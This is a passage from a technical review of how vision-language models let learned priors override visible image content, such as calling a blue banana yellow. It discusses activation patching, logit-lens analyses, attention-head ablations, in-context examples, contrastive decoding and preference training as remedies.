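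VELens seems to contradict this, since it detected material almost as well as colour in photographs from the same collection, but it tested broader categories. Veikherman and colleagues merged 50 labels into fifteen materials, so steel and brass both count as metal and cardboard counts as paper, while Zhang and colleagues asked about the individual words. The visual tokens may separate metal from wood much better than they separate steel from other metals. The models also differ, so the comparison can't settle the point.

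The prior still plays a partial role for colour. A colour word's grey-square score has a correlation of 0.42 with its rate of false answers, which accounts for under a fifth of the variation in the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the models' scores using a multiple of the grey-square score, false answers about colour fell by 12 to 17 points in the three models, but the same correction did nothing for material in Qwen and InternVL. Overall accuracy on colour rose by only 1.2 to 3.1 points because the corrected models also answered "no" more often about colours that were there. Raising the threshold for every "yes" might have worked nearly as well.

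## Where in the network the typical or the visible answer is selected

A VLM can encode a banana's blue colour in its visual tokens and still answer "yellow". To answer "blue", it must also carry that information to the last position of the sequence, where "blue" needs a higher logit than "yellow". Two studies from 2026 looked for the layers and attention heads that determine the answer, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge overrides a colour the network has already encoded. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the visible colour is the default and that a few attention heads have to bring in stored knowledge.

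### Reading a state and replacing a state

Both studies use activation patching and the logit lens, which Golovanevsky and colleagues had used to follow an answer from layer to layer. For a 32-layer model, a photograph of a blue banana and a question about its colour, the readings might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "yellow" | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
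| 8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | yellow |
| 17 | 8.2 | 8.4 | yellow |
| 18 | 9.3 | 8.7 | blue |
| 19 | 10.1 | 9.0 | blue |
| 32 | 21.4 | 17.9 | blue |

"Blue" overtakes "yellow" at layer 18 and ends 3.5 logits ahead, which makes it about 33 times as probable.

Activation patching can show whether an internal state affects the answer because it changes the state, whereas the logit lens only reads it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on the yellow banana and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs it on the blue banana, replaces one state with the corresponding saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the saved state contained colour information that the later layers used.

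Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only the parts of a network that deal with the difference between the two inputs. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues swapped the picture and kept the question, so they traced the colour, while Lietzow and colleagues swapped the question and kept the picture, so they traced whatever distinguishes the questions. This explains much of their disagreement.

### The layer where the visible colour takes the lead

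Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the logit lens to ten VLMs, using the 493 recoloured objects of Visual CounterFact. At each layer they took the highest logit among six forms of each colour word, such as "blue" and "Blue", because a model may give one form a high logit and another a low one. The visible colour's average rank in BLIP-2's vocabulary was 170th with a single form and about third with six.

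The overtaking layer is the first layer at which the visible colour leads and still leads in the next layer. The table gives its average position as a share of the network's depth. The last two columns come from a patching experiment on 100 images per model, described below.

| Model | Overtaking layer | Visible colour ahead at the last layer | Answers changed by patching all tokens | Answers changed by patching visual tokens only |
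|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 36% | 91% | 82% | 83% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 82% | 60% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% | 78% | 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 96% | 68% | 67% |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 82% | 57% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 72% | 72% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 84% | 84% |

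A model was not necessarily reliable just because the visible colour overtook the typical one early in the network. This happened at similar depths in LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B, but the visible colour finished ahead on 96% of images in one and 58% in the other. In the larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, the visible colour overtook earlier and finished ahead more often than in the smaller versions, while LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91%.

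The 58% comes from comparing only two colours at the first word of the answer, so it does not mean that InternVL2-8B answered "yellow" for the other 42%. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary at that point, so the models were about to write something else, perhaps an opening word such as "The". When the researchers later scored complete answers on 293 of the images, InternVL2-8B gave the visible colour for 83.6%, and Qwen2-VL-7B for 88.4%.

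The result was fairly stable across eight wordings of the question. In three of the smaller models, the winning colour matched the one from the original wording in 93.9% of cases. InternVL2-26B was less stable, at 80%. The researchers are more cautious about their size comparisons. When they asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, agreement fell to 48 to 54%, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to keywords.

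### Equal encoding in successes and failures

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested whether models had weaker evidence of the visible colour when they answered with the typical one. They measured the distance between a model's internal states for the blue and the yellow banana, three quarters of the way to the overtaking layer. They then divided the average distance when the model gave the visible colour by the average when it gave the typical colour. The ratio was between 0.81 and 1.20 in all ten models, and in six the two groups did not differ significantly. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B had significantly larger distances when it gave the visible colour. Trained classifiers could also detect the altered colour a tenth of the way through the network, about equally well in both groups.

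This supports the view that the visible colour was in the network even when the model did not report it, although the researchers concede that classifiers trained on specific colour labels would test this more directly. The evidence is also weaker because some of the supposed failures were probably not wrong answers. For InternVL2-8B, 212 of 493 images (43%) were classed as failures in the comparison, but the model's complete answers were wrong on only about 16%.

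Across the seven smaller models, the share of images on which the visible colour won had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the final gap between the two logits, but only 0.198 with the distance between states. They conclude that the final gap, not the strength of encoding, predicts success.

The 0.847 correlation is close to inevitable, because the visible colour wins when the gap is positive and so tends to win more often in models with larger average gaps. The 0.198 correlation is weak evidence that encoding doesn't matter, because with seven models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.8. Distances are also hard to compare between models because each network has its own scale, and they ranged from 3.8 in LLaVA-Next to 179 in Janus-Pro. Comparing successes and failures within each model avoids these problems, so it is better evidence.

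### Patching the whole sequence

To test causation, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of the models on the blue banana and, at a layer near the overtaking point, replaced internal states with those from the yellow banana. Replacing only the state at the last position, the usual method in text-only models, changed the answer from the visible to the typical colour in 0 to 1% of cases. Replacing the states at every position changed it in 60 to 84%. They take this as proof that the chosen layer causes the decision, and as a sign that replacing only the last state does not work for VLMs.

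The flip rate of 60 to 84% can't show which layer selects the answer. Each layer computes its output only from the states that enter it, so if all of those states come from the yellow banana, the model must give the answer it gave for the yellow banana. This is true at any layer. The flip rate is therefore just the share of images on which the model answered "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one. No answer changed in the opposite direction in 900 attempts, but that also follows from the design, because a model given the states of a yellow banana would not be expected to answer "blue". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which uses patching on a text-only model, changes only one position because replacing all the states determines the answer.

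Patching the visual tokens alone changed nearly as many answers as patching everything in seven of the nine models, and patching the text tokens alone changed 0 to 2%, so the colour information that determines the answer is still almost entirely in the visual tokens at that depth. The visual tokens accounted for only 70% of the effect in Qwen2-VL-7B and 81% in InternVL2-8B, so some colour information had probably moved to the text positions by then.

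The "yellow" in this experiment comes from a picture of a yellow banana, not from the model's memory, and most of the answers that changed were correct before the patch. The experiment therefore shows how a correct "blue" depends on the visual tokens, but not how a remembered "yellow" overrides it.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering three of the smaller models. They subtracted the average state for ordinary pictures from the average for recoloured ones and added the difference at every position. In a second version, they changed only selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a state into many features, few of which are active at once. The best gains were 2.0 points for LLaVA-1.5, 3.4 for Qwen2-VL and 3.8 for InternVL2, where 14 answers improved and 3 got worse. These gains are somewhat overstated because the best of five layers was picked using the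 same 293 images used for scoring. The best layers were early, between 3 and 12. At InternVL2's overtaking layer, steering gained at most 0.3 points.

### One picture with two questions

Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture of the blue banana and changed the question from "What color is this banana here?" to "What color is a banana usually?" They studied Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion parameters), LLaVA-Next (7 billion) and PaliGemma (3 and 10 billion). For each model, they used only the images where it answered the first question with the visible colour and the second with the typical colour, which left between 73 and 212 of 467 images.

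They patched the last position at every layer, in both directions. To measure how far a patch moved the answer, they calculated a restoration score:

restoration = (patched lead − original lead) / (source lead − original lead)

Each lead is the logit of the typical colour minus that of the visible one. The original lead comes from the run that receives the patch, before patching, and the source lead comes from the run that supplies the state. Suppose "yellow" leads by 3 logits after the "usually" question and "blue" leads by 5 after the "this" question, so the source lead is −5. If a patch from the "this" run cuts the lead of "yellow" from 3 to 1, the score is (1 − 3) / (−5 − 3) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the patch reproduced the whole difference between the questions.

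In all five models, most of the change built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network. States patched in from the "this" run started to change answers at earlier layers than states from the "usually" run. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, patches from the "this" run changed half of the answers by layer 18, and patches from the "usually" run did so by layer 21. In LLaVA-Next, which has 32 layers, the corresponding layers were 12 and 31.

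The researchers then patched each attention head separately and labelled the heads whose scores were more than two standard deviations from the average. These were 2.5 to 4.8% of all heads, which they present as a sign that a small part of the network is responsible. But the cutoff largely determines that share, since about 4.6% of a normal distribution is more than two standard deviations from its average. Most of the labelled heads, which Lietzow and colleagues call promoting heads, pushed the answer towards the one in the source run. The others pushed against it.

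The stronger evidence comes from removing the promoting heads by setting their output at the last position to zero:

| Model | Images used | Heads removed | Typical answers changed ("usually") | Visible answers changed ("this") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
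| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without the attention heads that pushed towards the typical answer, the models mostly gave the blue banana's visible colour, even when the question was about bananas in general. Setting a head's output to zero is crude because it removes everything the head does, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching instead in most situations. But general damage is an unlikely explanation here, because the models still gave the visible answers. Removing the heads that pushed towards the visible answer changed at most 19.2% of typical answers.

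The number of attention heads involved in selecting the answer varies by model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, of the answers that changed when the whole group of heads was removed, 85.5% could not be changed by removing any one head alone. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the typical answers. Removing feed-forward stages changed fewer answers than removing heads, though the effect came close in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, at 74%. This fits the view that feed-forward stages store the facts and attention heads determine whether those facts reach the answer.

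The result also holds for some conflicts that don't involve colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on up to 33 images per model from WHOOPS!, a collection of pictures that violate common sense, such as a snowplow clearing sand. They found most of the same promoting heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the heads changed 38 to 59% of the typical answers and 4 to 14% of the visible ones. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

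### Routing heads and writing heads

The promoting heads seem to do two kinds of work. A writing head adds the answer itself to the state at the last position. Lietzow and colleagues identified writing heads by subtracting a head's output after the "usually" question from its output after the "this" question and applying the logit lens to the difference. If "blue" ranks among the top 20 words, the head's output directly favours it. In a few late-layer heads, the visible colour was in the top 20 in more than 80% of cases.

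The visible colour almost never appeared in most of the other labelled heads, yet the answer depended on them. These routing heads influence what information later layers receive. Suppose a routing head takes 60% of its input from the visual tokens after "What color is this banana here?" and 40% after "What color is a banana usually?" After the second question, less information about the blue patches reaches the last position through that head, and more comes from the words of the question. A writing head in a later layer then uses the result to raise the logit for "yellow".

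In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Next, the labelled heads gave the visual tokens 19 to 24 percentage points more attention on average after the "this" question. In PaliGemma, the heads' attention to the visual tokens hardly changed, although removing these heads had even larger effects. The researchers infer that PaliGemma's heads attend to the same places but copy different information from them. So attention to the image does not reliably show which answer a model will give, as the steering results for Janus-Pro also suggested.

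### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lietzow and colleagues changed most answers by patching the last token, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that it had almost no effect. The discrepancy is partly explained by which tokens differ between the two runs. In models such as Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, which Veikherman and colleagues tested, the visual tokens come before the question, so changing the question affects only the text tokens, including the last one. Changing the picture alters hundreds of visual tokens. If a researcher then replaces only the last token's state at a middle layer, the later layers can still get "blue" from the visual tokens and undo the replacement.

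The choice of layer matters even more. Where the patched layer can be compared with the overtaking layer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched slightly too early. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, they patched at layer 12, but overtaking happens at layer 13.5 on average. Lietzow and colleagues tested every layer. As a check, they also swapped the picture while keeping the question the same, and last-token patching worked then too, in the second half of the network. Last-token patching works for VLMs, but only after the colour has reached the last position.

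In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots to measure where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer stops depending on the visual tokens and starts depending on the last token. Replacing the visual tokens changed the model's count up to about layer 15 of 28. From layer 15 their influence fell sharply while the last token's rose, peaking at layer 23. The logit lens results were consistent with this, as the right number reached the top ten words between layers 19 and 26 and first place at layers 27 and 28.

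The second disagreement is over which source is the default, though the two studies agree more here than their titles suggest. When asked about the picture, all ten of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' models gave the visible colour in most cases. The logit lens often ranks the typical colour above the visible one in the early layers, but its readings there are unreliable.

Lietzow and colleagues also use "default" in a narrow sense, to mean the answer a model gives after researchers remove the heads that distinguish "this" from "usually". Those heads may mainly pass on the instruction to answer from general knowledge, and without that instruction a model would naturally report what is in the picture. The researchers acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how the network handles the two questions.

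Their picture-swapping check shows that the results depend heavily on how the heads are identified. It found a different set of heads, 61% of which were also in the first set. Removing the promoting heads changed 40.6% of visible answers but only 1.4% of typical answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Visible answers also changed more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (9.0% against 0.5%) and LLaVA-Next (32.1% against 3.8%), while typical answers still changed more in the two PaliGemma models. In three of the five models, then, some heads matter more for the visible colour than for the typical one. Lietzow and colleagues still conclude that visible answers are more robust, because 40.6% is well below the 68 to 96% of typical answers that depended on the first set of heads. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that the visible answer needs no special heads.

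Their choice of images also limits what can be learned from their study about the banana error. They kept only images for which the model answered both questions correctly, so they excluded every case in which it called a blue banana yellow. The heads they found explain how a model gives the typical colour when it should. The same heads may also cause the banana error by becoming active after a "this" question, but neither study tested that.

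### Counting and larger models

Neither study covers counting, where models give the typical answer far more often than they do for colour. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested counting in three small VLMs, using 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures from Vo and colleagues' test set. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the altered ones. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary counting photographs to read a number from the last position at each layer. In about half of the cases where this model gave the typical number, a classifier gave the visible number a probability above 50% at some middle layer, but the typical number was favoured later. The share was 62.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

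They then replaced the last state in the run on the ordinary picture with the last state from the run on the altered picture. This had almost no effect up to about layer 21 of 36. Most of the effect appeared during the attention stage of layer 27, which raised the logit of the altered number relative to the typical one by 0.16. The feed-forward stage of that layer added nothing. The timing matches what Che and colleagues found for dots.

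The small size of the effect suggests a different failure from the one with colour. Replacing the state after the last layer reproduces the altered picture's answer completely, yet even this moved the gap between the right number and the typical one by only 0.30 logits. An extra leg in the picture therefore raised the probability of the right number relative to the typical one by a factor of only about 1.35. Judging by the classifiers, the last position held some information about the visible number, but little of it reached the answer. With a recoloured object, the visible colour usually has a clear lead by the end of the network.

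A late change of answer also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) applied the logit lens while the model judged which of several dots a line would hit. The middle layers favoured the correct dot, "1", but from about layer 45 of 64 the favoured answer shifted to "5", as in human reports. When the researchers made the answer begin with "The topmost dot is the", "1" remained the favoured answer through the final layer, with a probability of 0.94. The test covered one visual illusion with ten trials per wording, so it shows only that such late reversals can happen in a model of this size.

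Other work suggests that studies of the last position miss an earlier step. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave VLMs a passage that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork, for example by naming the wrong artist for a painting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered with the artist it had learned in 4% of cases when the prompt named the painting and in 52% when the prompt showed a picture of it. The gap was smaller in the 72-billion-parameter version, at 14.5% with the name and 24.5% with the picture.

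In the smaller models, Paraselli and colleagues switched off five consecutive feed-forward stages at the tokens of the pictured painting or person. Doing this in early to middle layers made the models rely less on stored facts. They attribute this to these stages adding stored facts to the tokens. With a written name, attention to the conflicting passage suppresses this step in time, but the network takes longer to identify something in a picture. If the same happens with a banana, the network may add "yellow" to the banana's visual tokens long before the attention heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified become active, and those heads would only pass it on. Lietzow and colleagues note that their method may underestimate such earlier components. However, Paraselli and colleagues studied conflicts between a text and memory, in which the picture never contradicts the stored fact.

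The evidence on mechanisms comes almost entirely from open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The largest model in either main study is Qwen2-VL-72B, from 2024, on which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran the logit lens and patching but not steering. Outside researchers can't patch the leading commercial models because they have no access to the internal states. Both studies also examine answers that a model gives immediately. A model that reasons first writes hundreds of words before answering, and those words may already include "blue" or "yellow".

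## Methods that shift answers towards the image

When a remedy corrects a VLM's answers without giving it new information about the picture, the model probably already had the evidence and the prior outweighed it. If an answer improves only when the model gets a closer view of the object, the evidence from the original picture was probably too weak. Most remedies so far have had small effects. In *CounterCount*, warnings, blurred surroundings, reasoning and extra attention each raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3 to 5 points. Golovanevsky and colleagues got larger effects with steering vectors but tested them only on colour and size. Solved examples in the prompt help much more, at least in large models.

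### Solved examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues at Princeton University used in-context learning, which means putting solved examples before the question without changing the model's parameters. They gave up to 32 examples, each with a picture, a question and the right answer. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count, but they can show it that the task is to count the legs in the picture rather than recall the usual number.

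The five tasks are to identify the number of an animal's legs, an animal's colour, a traffic sign's shape, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. The main test has 650 factual and 510 counterfactual pictures, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Google's Gemini image generator made or redrew both kinds, so their style doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers kept a picture only if two people independently chose the intended answer. They spread the examples evenly over the possible answers, and mixed factual and counterfactual pictures equally where they could, so a model couldn't gain by repeating the most common answer. They averaged the results over ten sets of examples.

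Sixteen examples raised accuracy on counterfactual pictures by 27.2 points in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. On factual pictures, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the larger model and fell by 1.6 points in the smaller one. If the examples had mainly taught the models how to write their answers, accuracy should have improved about equally on both kinds of picture.

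Wang and colleagues also tested models of about 30 billion parameters from four other families, and report overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points across the five families. Two of these totals don't match the results for the separate tasks. The reported gains are 18.3 points for InternVL3.5 and 15.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, but the task results imply gains of about 3 and 2 points. The table therefore gives the change in points for each task, combining factual and counterfactual pictures.

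| Model | Leg count | Colour | Shape | Direction | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | +0.6 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +1.0 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +20.7 | +11.5 | +9.8 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +16.6 | +13.4 | +16.7 | +44.5 | +6.5 |
| Gemma-4 31B | +34.4 | +9.6 | +5.8 | +10.3 | −0.8 |

Counting improved greatly in three families and hardly at all in the other two. Qwen3.5's large gain on direction probably has little to do with priors, because the examples seem to have clarified the question. Without examples, it scored 15% on the direction of simple drawn objects, close to chance for six options, and with sixteen examples it scored 99.9%.

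Small models gained little from solved examples, and some got worse. Accuracy on counterfactual directions fell by 11.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lost 41.8 points on the direction task overall. To test whether models use the answers in the examples, the researchers shuffled the answers among 32 simple drawings. Accuracy fell from 81.1 to 57.5% in the largest Qwen3-VL but only from 63.7 to 63.4% in the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. A model that doesn't use the match between answers and pictures can't benefit from solved examples, so its low gain doesn't show whether it could count legs in an image.

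### The cost on ordinary pictures

Wang and colleagues report that sixteen examples lowered accuracy on factual leg counts by 7.0 points in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 6.3 in the largest version. This loss is uncertain, because their other figures for the 32-billion-parameter model, combined with the numbers of pictures, imply that its accuracy on factual pictures rose by about 7 points. Its overall counting accuracy rose from 33.0 to 53.7%, and its accuracy on counterfactual pictures rose from 4.2 to 35.8%.

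The drawback is clearer for colour. In the same model, accuracy on factual pictures fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, while accuracy on counterfactual pictures rose from 70.0% to 96.7%. Half of the colour pictures were counterfactual, so overall accuracy rose in this test. In everyday photographs, where almost every object has its normal colour, the 3.8-point loss on factual pictures would outweigh the gain on counterfactual ones.

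Examples also make the prompt longer, which takes more memory and time, and they require labelled pictures for the same task. The choice of pictures also affects accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model's counting accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets of examples.

### What the examples change inside the network

The researchers used the logit lens and a related method to find which words each visual token favours. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens favour "peacock", which points to the typical answer, and others favour "leg", which marks the parts to count. An average token receives 0.39% of the answer position's attention to the picture. With sixteen examples, "peacock" tokens in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 0.29 percentage points of this attention, and "leg" tokens gained 0.12.

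The 4-billion-parameter version showed a similar shift, losing 0.34 points and gaining 0.06, but its answers improved much less. The shift therefore can't be enough to correct the answer.

Blocking tokens tests cause better. In prompts without examples, Wang and colleagues stopped the answer position from reading the tokens that favoured the animal's name. Qwen3-VL's counting accuracy rose from 32.1 to 46.3%, and its colour accuracy from 80.3 to 95.3%. Blocking the same number of random tokens lowered counting accuracy to 28.2%. In Gemma-4, blocking the animal tokens raised counting accuracy from 40.9 to 58.8%. This is good evidence that recognising the animal helps cause the typical answer. It is also consistent with the gain Vo and colleagues got by removing an object's surroundings.

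On factual pictures, the same block lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 4.7 points on counting and 2.4 on colour. It is also impractical as a remedy because someone has to specify the misleading word for each picture.

### Missing ability or a strong prior

Results from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL suggest that its errors on altered animals come from its prior rather than an inability to count. Without examples, it counted up to eight drawn circles correctly 93.8% of the time, but gave the right number of legs for only 4.2% of animals with altered leg counts. Sixteen examples can hardly have taught it to count, so it must already have been able to count most of the legs it got right after seeing them.

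The content of the examples also matters, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Counting accuracy was 32.1% without examples and fell to 28.4% when the researchers replaced the example pictures with blank ones. Examples about an animal's colour raised it to 34.6%, and examples of counting plain shapes raised it to 43.5%, about half of the full gain.

At least three other factors could contribute to the gain. The first, which follows from the odds formula, is a change in the model's prior. The animals in the examples have one to five legs about equally often, so a model that learns from them should no longer favour four. The examples would then replace the prior for this prompt without making the model use the picture any better. Examples with plain shapes, which contain no unusual animals, still gave half of the gain, so a changed prior for animals may account for some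 or all of the other half.

The wording of the question may also have mattered. The counting prompt used the number 4 to show how to write the answer, and 4 is also the typical answer for every mammal. This may have made models more likely to answer 4 when the prompt had no examples, and sixteen examples with varied answers would have weakened the effect.

Examples also show the model which answers are possible. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models about atypical pictures, either listing the options or letting them answer freely. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.1% of the time with listed options and 80.5% without them, and GPT-5.1 was right 77.5% and 68.5% of the time. The Princeton prompts for colour and direction already listed the options, so showing the possible answers matters most for counting.

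### Where examples fail

Examples help little when a model lacks the visual skill a task requires. On altered animals, the gain from examples was smaller for those with four or five legs. Another test used 450 drawings of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which no typical number exists. Examples with a given number of shapes did not reliably improve counting of that number, and accuracy for 10 and 15 shapes was lower than without examples.

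Even on animals, Qwen3-VL still got 64% of the counterfactual pictures wrong after sixteen examples, and Gemma-4 got 30% wrong. Some of these errors may come from the prior, but others look like counting mistakes. Vo and colleagues had earlier seen a similar mixture when they gave o4-mini two solved examples and a hint. Wang and colleagues think the examples in that study had little effect because they were few and lacked variety.

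### Subtracting the scores for a distorted picture

Contrastive decoding tries to weaken the prior by arithmetic. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran a VLM twice on the same question, once with the real picture and once with a copy covered in random noise. In one of their examples, more noise made "black" less probable for a black banana and "yellow" and "green" more probable. They reasoned that the noisy run reveals the prior, and combined the two runs as follows:

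new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the real picture − α × logit with the noisy picture

With α set to 1, the method doubles each word's logit from the real picture and subtracts its logit from the noisy one. It also excludes every word whose probability with the real picture is less than a tenth of the most probable word's. Without this rule, the subtraction could promote absurd words that happened to score very low in the noisy run.

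Take a picture of a blue banana that a model calls yellow. The numbers are invented:

| | Yellow | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, real picture | 10.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Probability, real picture | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Logit, noisy picture | 9.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| New logit | 10.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| New probability | 7.6% | 92.4% | excluded |

The noise lowered the logit for "blue" by four and the logit for "yellow" by only half, so the subtraction favours "blue". "Green" is excluded because 3.5% is less than a tenth of 70.5%.

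The method leaves the prior in place. If the noise destroys all the evidence, the noisy run contains only the prior, and the subtraction doubles the visual term of the odds formula while leaving the prior at full strength. The answer can therefore change only if the evidence in the picture is at least half as strong as the prior. The next table shows when this happens, measured by the lead of "blue" over "yellow" in logits. The third row repeats the earlier example, with prior odds of 900 to 1 and evidence of 50 to 1.

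| Case | Real picture | Noisy picture | After subtraction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise hides the blue | −1.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 | blue |
| Blue still shows through the noise | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | yellow |
| Blue is far behind | −2.9 | −6.8 | +1.0 | yellow |
| The picture itself favours yellow | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | yellow |

In the third case, "blue" would win after the subtraction, but the rule against improbable words has already excluded it because it trails by more than 2.3 logits. In the fourth, the real picture adds to the error, perhaps because the fruit's shape makes it easier to recognise as a banana. Subtraction then widens the wrong answer's lead.

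Doubling the visual term can also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a yellow banana lies in greenish light, and "yellow" leads "green" by 1.0 logit with the real picture and by 2.5 with the noisy one. Doubling the first lead and subtracting the second puts "green" ahead by 0.5, even though the prior favoured the correct answer.

### Why contrastive decoding seemed to work

Leng and colleagues compared their method with sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. They reported that the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one part of POPE from 83.3% to 87.7%. On the colour questions of another benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's score rose only from 151 to 153 out of 200, less than the variation between runs, while InstructBLIP's rose from 97 to 123.

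Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced the improvement on POPE to two side effects. One is that the rule about improbable words often leaves only one candidate, so the model effectively gives its most probable answer every time. For instance, when LLaVA-1.5 gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, the rule excluded "yes". Always choosing the most probable word has the same effect and needs no second run.

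The other side effect was a push towards "yes". With noisy pictures LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered "no", so subtracting those scores favoured "yes". On a part of POPE where the model had said "yes" too rarely, accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6%. On another part, where it already said "yes" to 54% of the questions, accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0%. Half of the right answers on POPE are "yes", so a general push towards "yes" can raise accuracy even if the model uses the picture no better.

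Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, then measured the shift for each question. In LLaVA-1.5, subtracting the noisy run's scores moved 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". The noisy run still contained information about whether the object was present, so the subtraction cancelled much of it, as in the second row of the table. Adding the same constant to every question gave 86.9% accuracy on POPE, higher than any of three contrastive methods and the 85.5% from always choosing the most probable word.

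The result was the same for captions. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 57.4% of captions with sampling, 57.2% with contrastive decoding and 50.0% when it always took the most probable word. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the scores that contrastive decoding subtracts with random numbers of similar size, the share was 51.4%.

This is strong evidence against the explanation for the gains on object questions. Neither critique tested recoloured bananas, where "yellow" has a real lead over other colours that noise might expose. But Zhang and colleagues' correction, derived from a grey square, barely raised overall accuracy on ordinary colour questions. *Mask What Matters* (2026) removes the most relevant part of the picture for the second run instead of adding noise everywhere. This could help when the colour shows through the noise, but would not help when the picture itself favours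 the typical answer. *ClearSight* (2025) notes that, on ordinary pictures, the second run also greatly lengthens processing and subtracting the language prior makes the text less coherent.

### Training on preference pairs and altered pictures

Training can change the balance between picture and prior for good. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, used a form of preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two options. Usually the options are two answers to the same question, which a model can often tell apart without looking at the picture. Luo and colleagues kept the question and answer fixed and paired a good picture with a spoiled one, which they had blurred, pixelated or edited. Training increases this margin:

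margin = new P(answer | good picture) / old P(answer | good picture) − new P(answer | spoiled picture) / old P(answer | spoiled picture)

Suppose the old model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 with the good picture and 0.4 with the spoiled one. If training moves these to 0.6 and 0.3, the margin rises from 0 to 0.6/0.5 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. The words are the same in both cases, so the difference can only come from the picture.

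The test has 300 questions, each with one picture that fits the typical answer and two that don't, such as a football shaped like a ring. Each question follows a statement that suggests the typical answer. Training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 29.7% to 34.2% on the atypical pictures and from 71.3% to 75.0% on the typical ones. Scores on general benchmarks also rose slightly, so the researchers found no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

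The gain is small compared with the remaining gap to people, who scored 98.3% on the atypical pictures. When the researchers trained on pairs of answers instead, the model reached 31.3%, so the choice of picture pairs accounts for about 3 points of the gain. Cambrian-8B gained more, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but it had often failed to answer in one word as instructed. A manual check of those failures put its accuracy before training at about 48%, so the rise may largely come from following that instruction more often.

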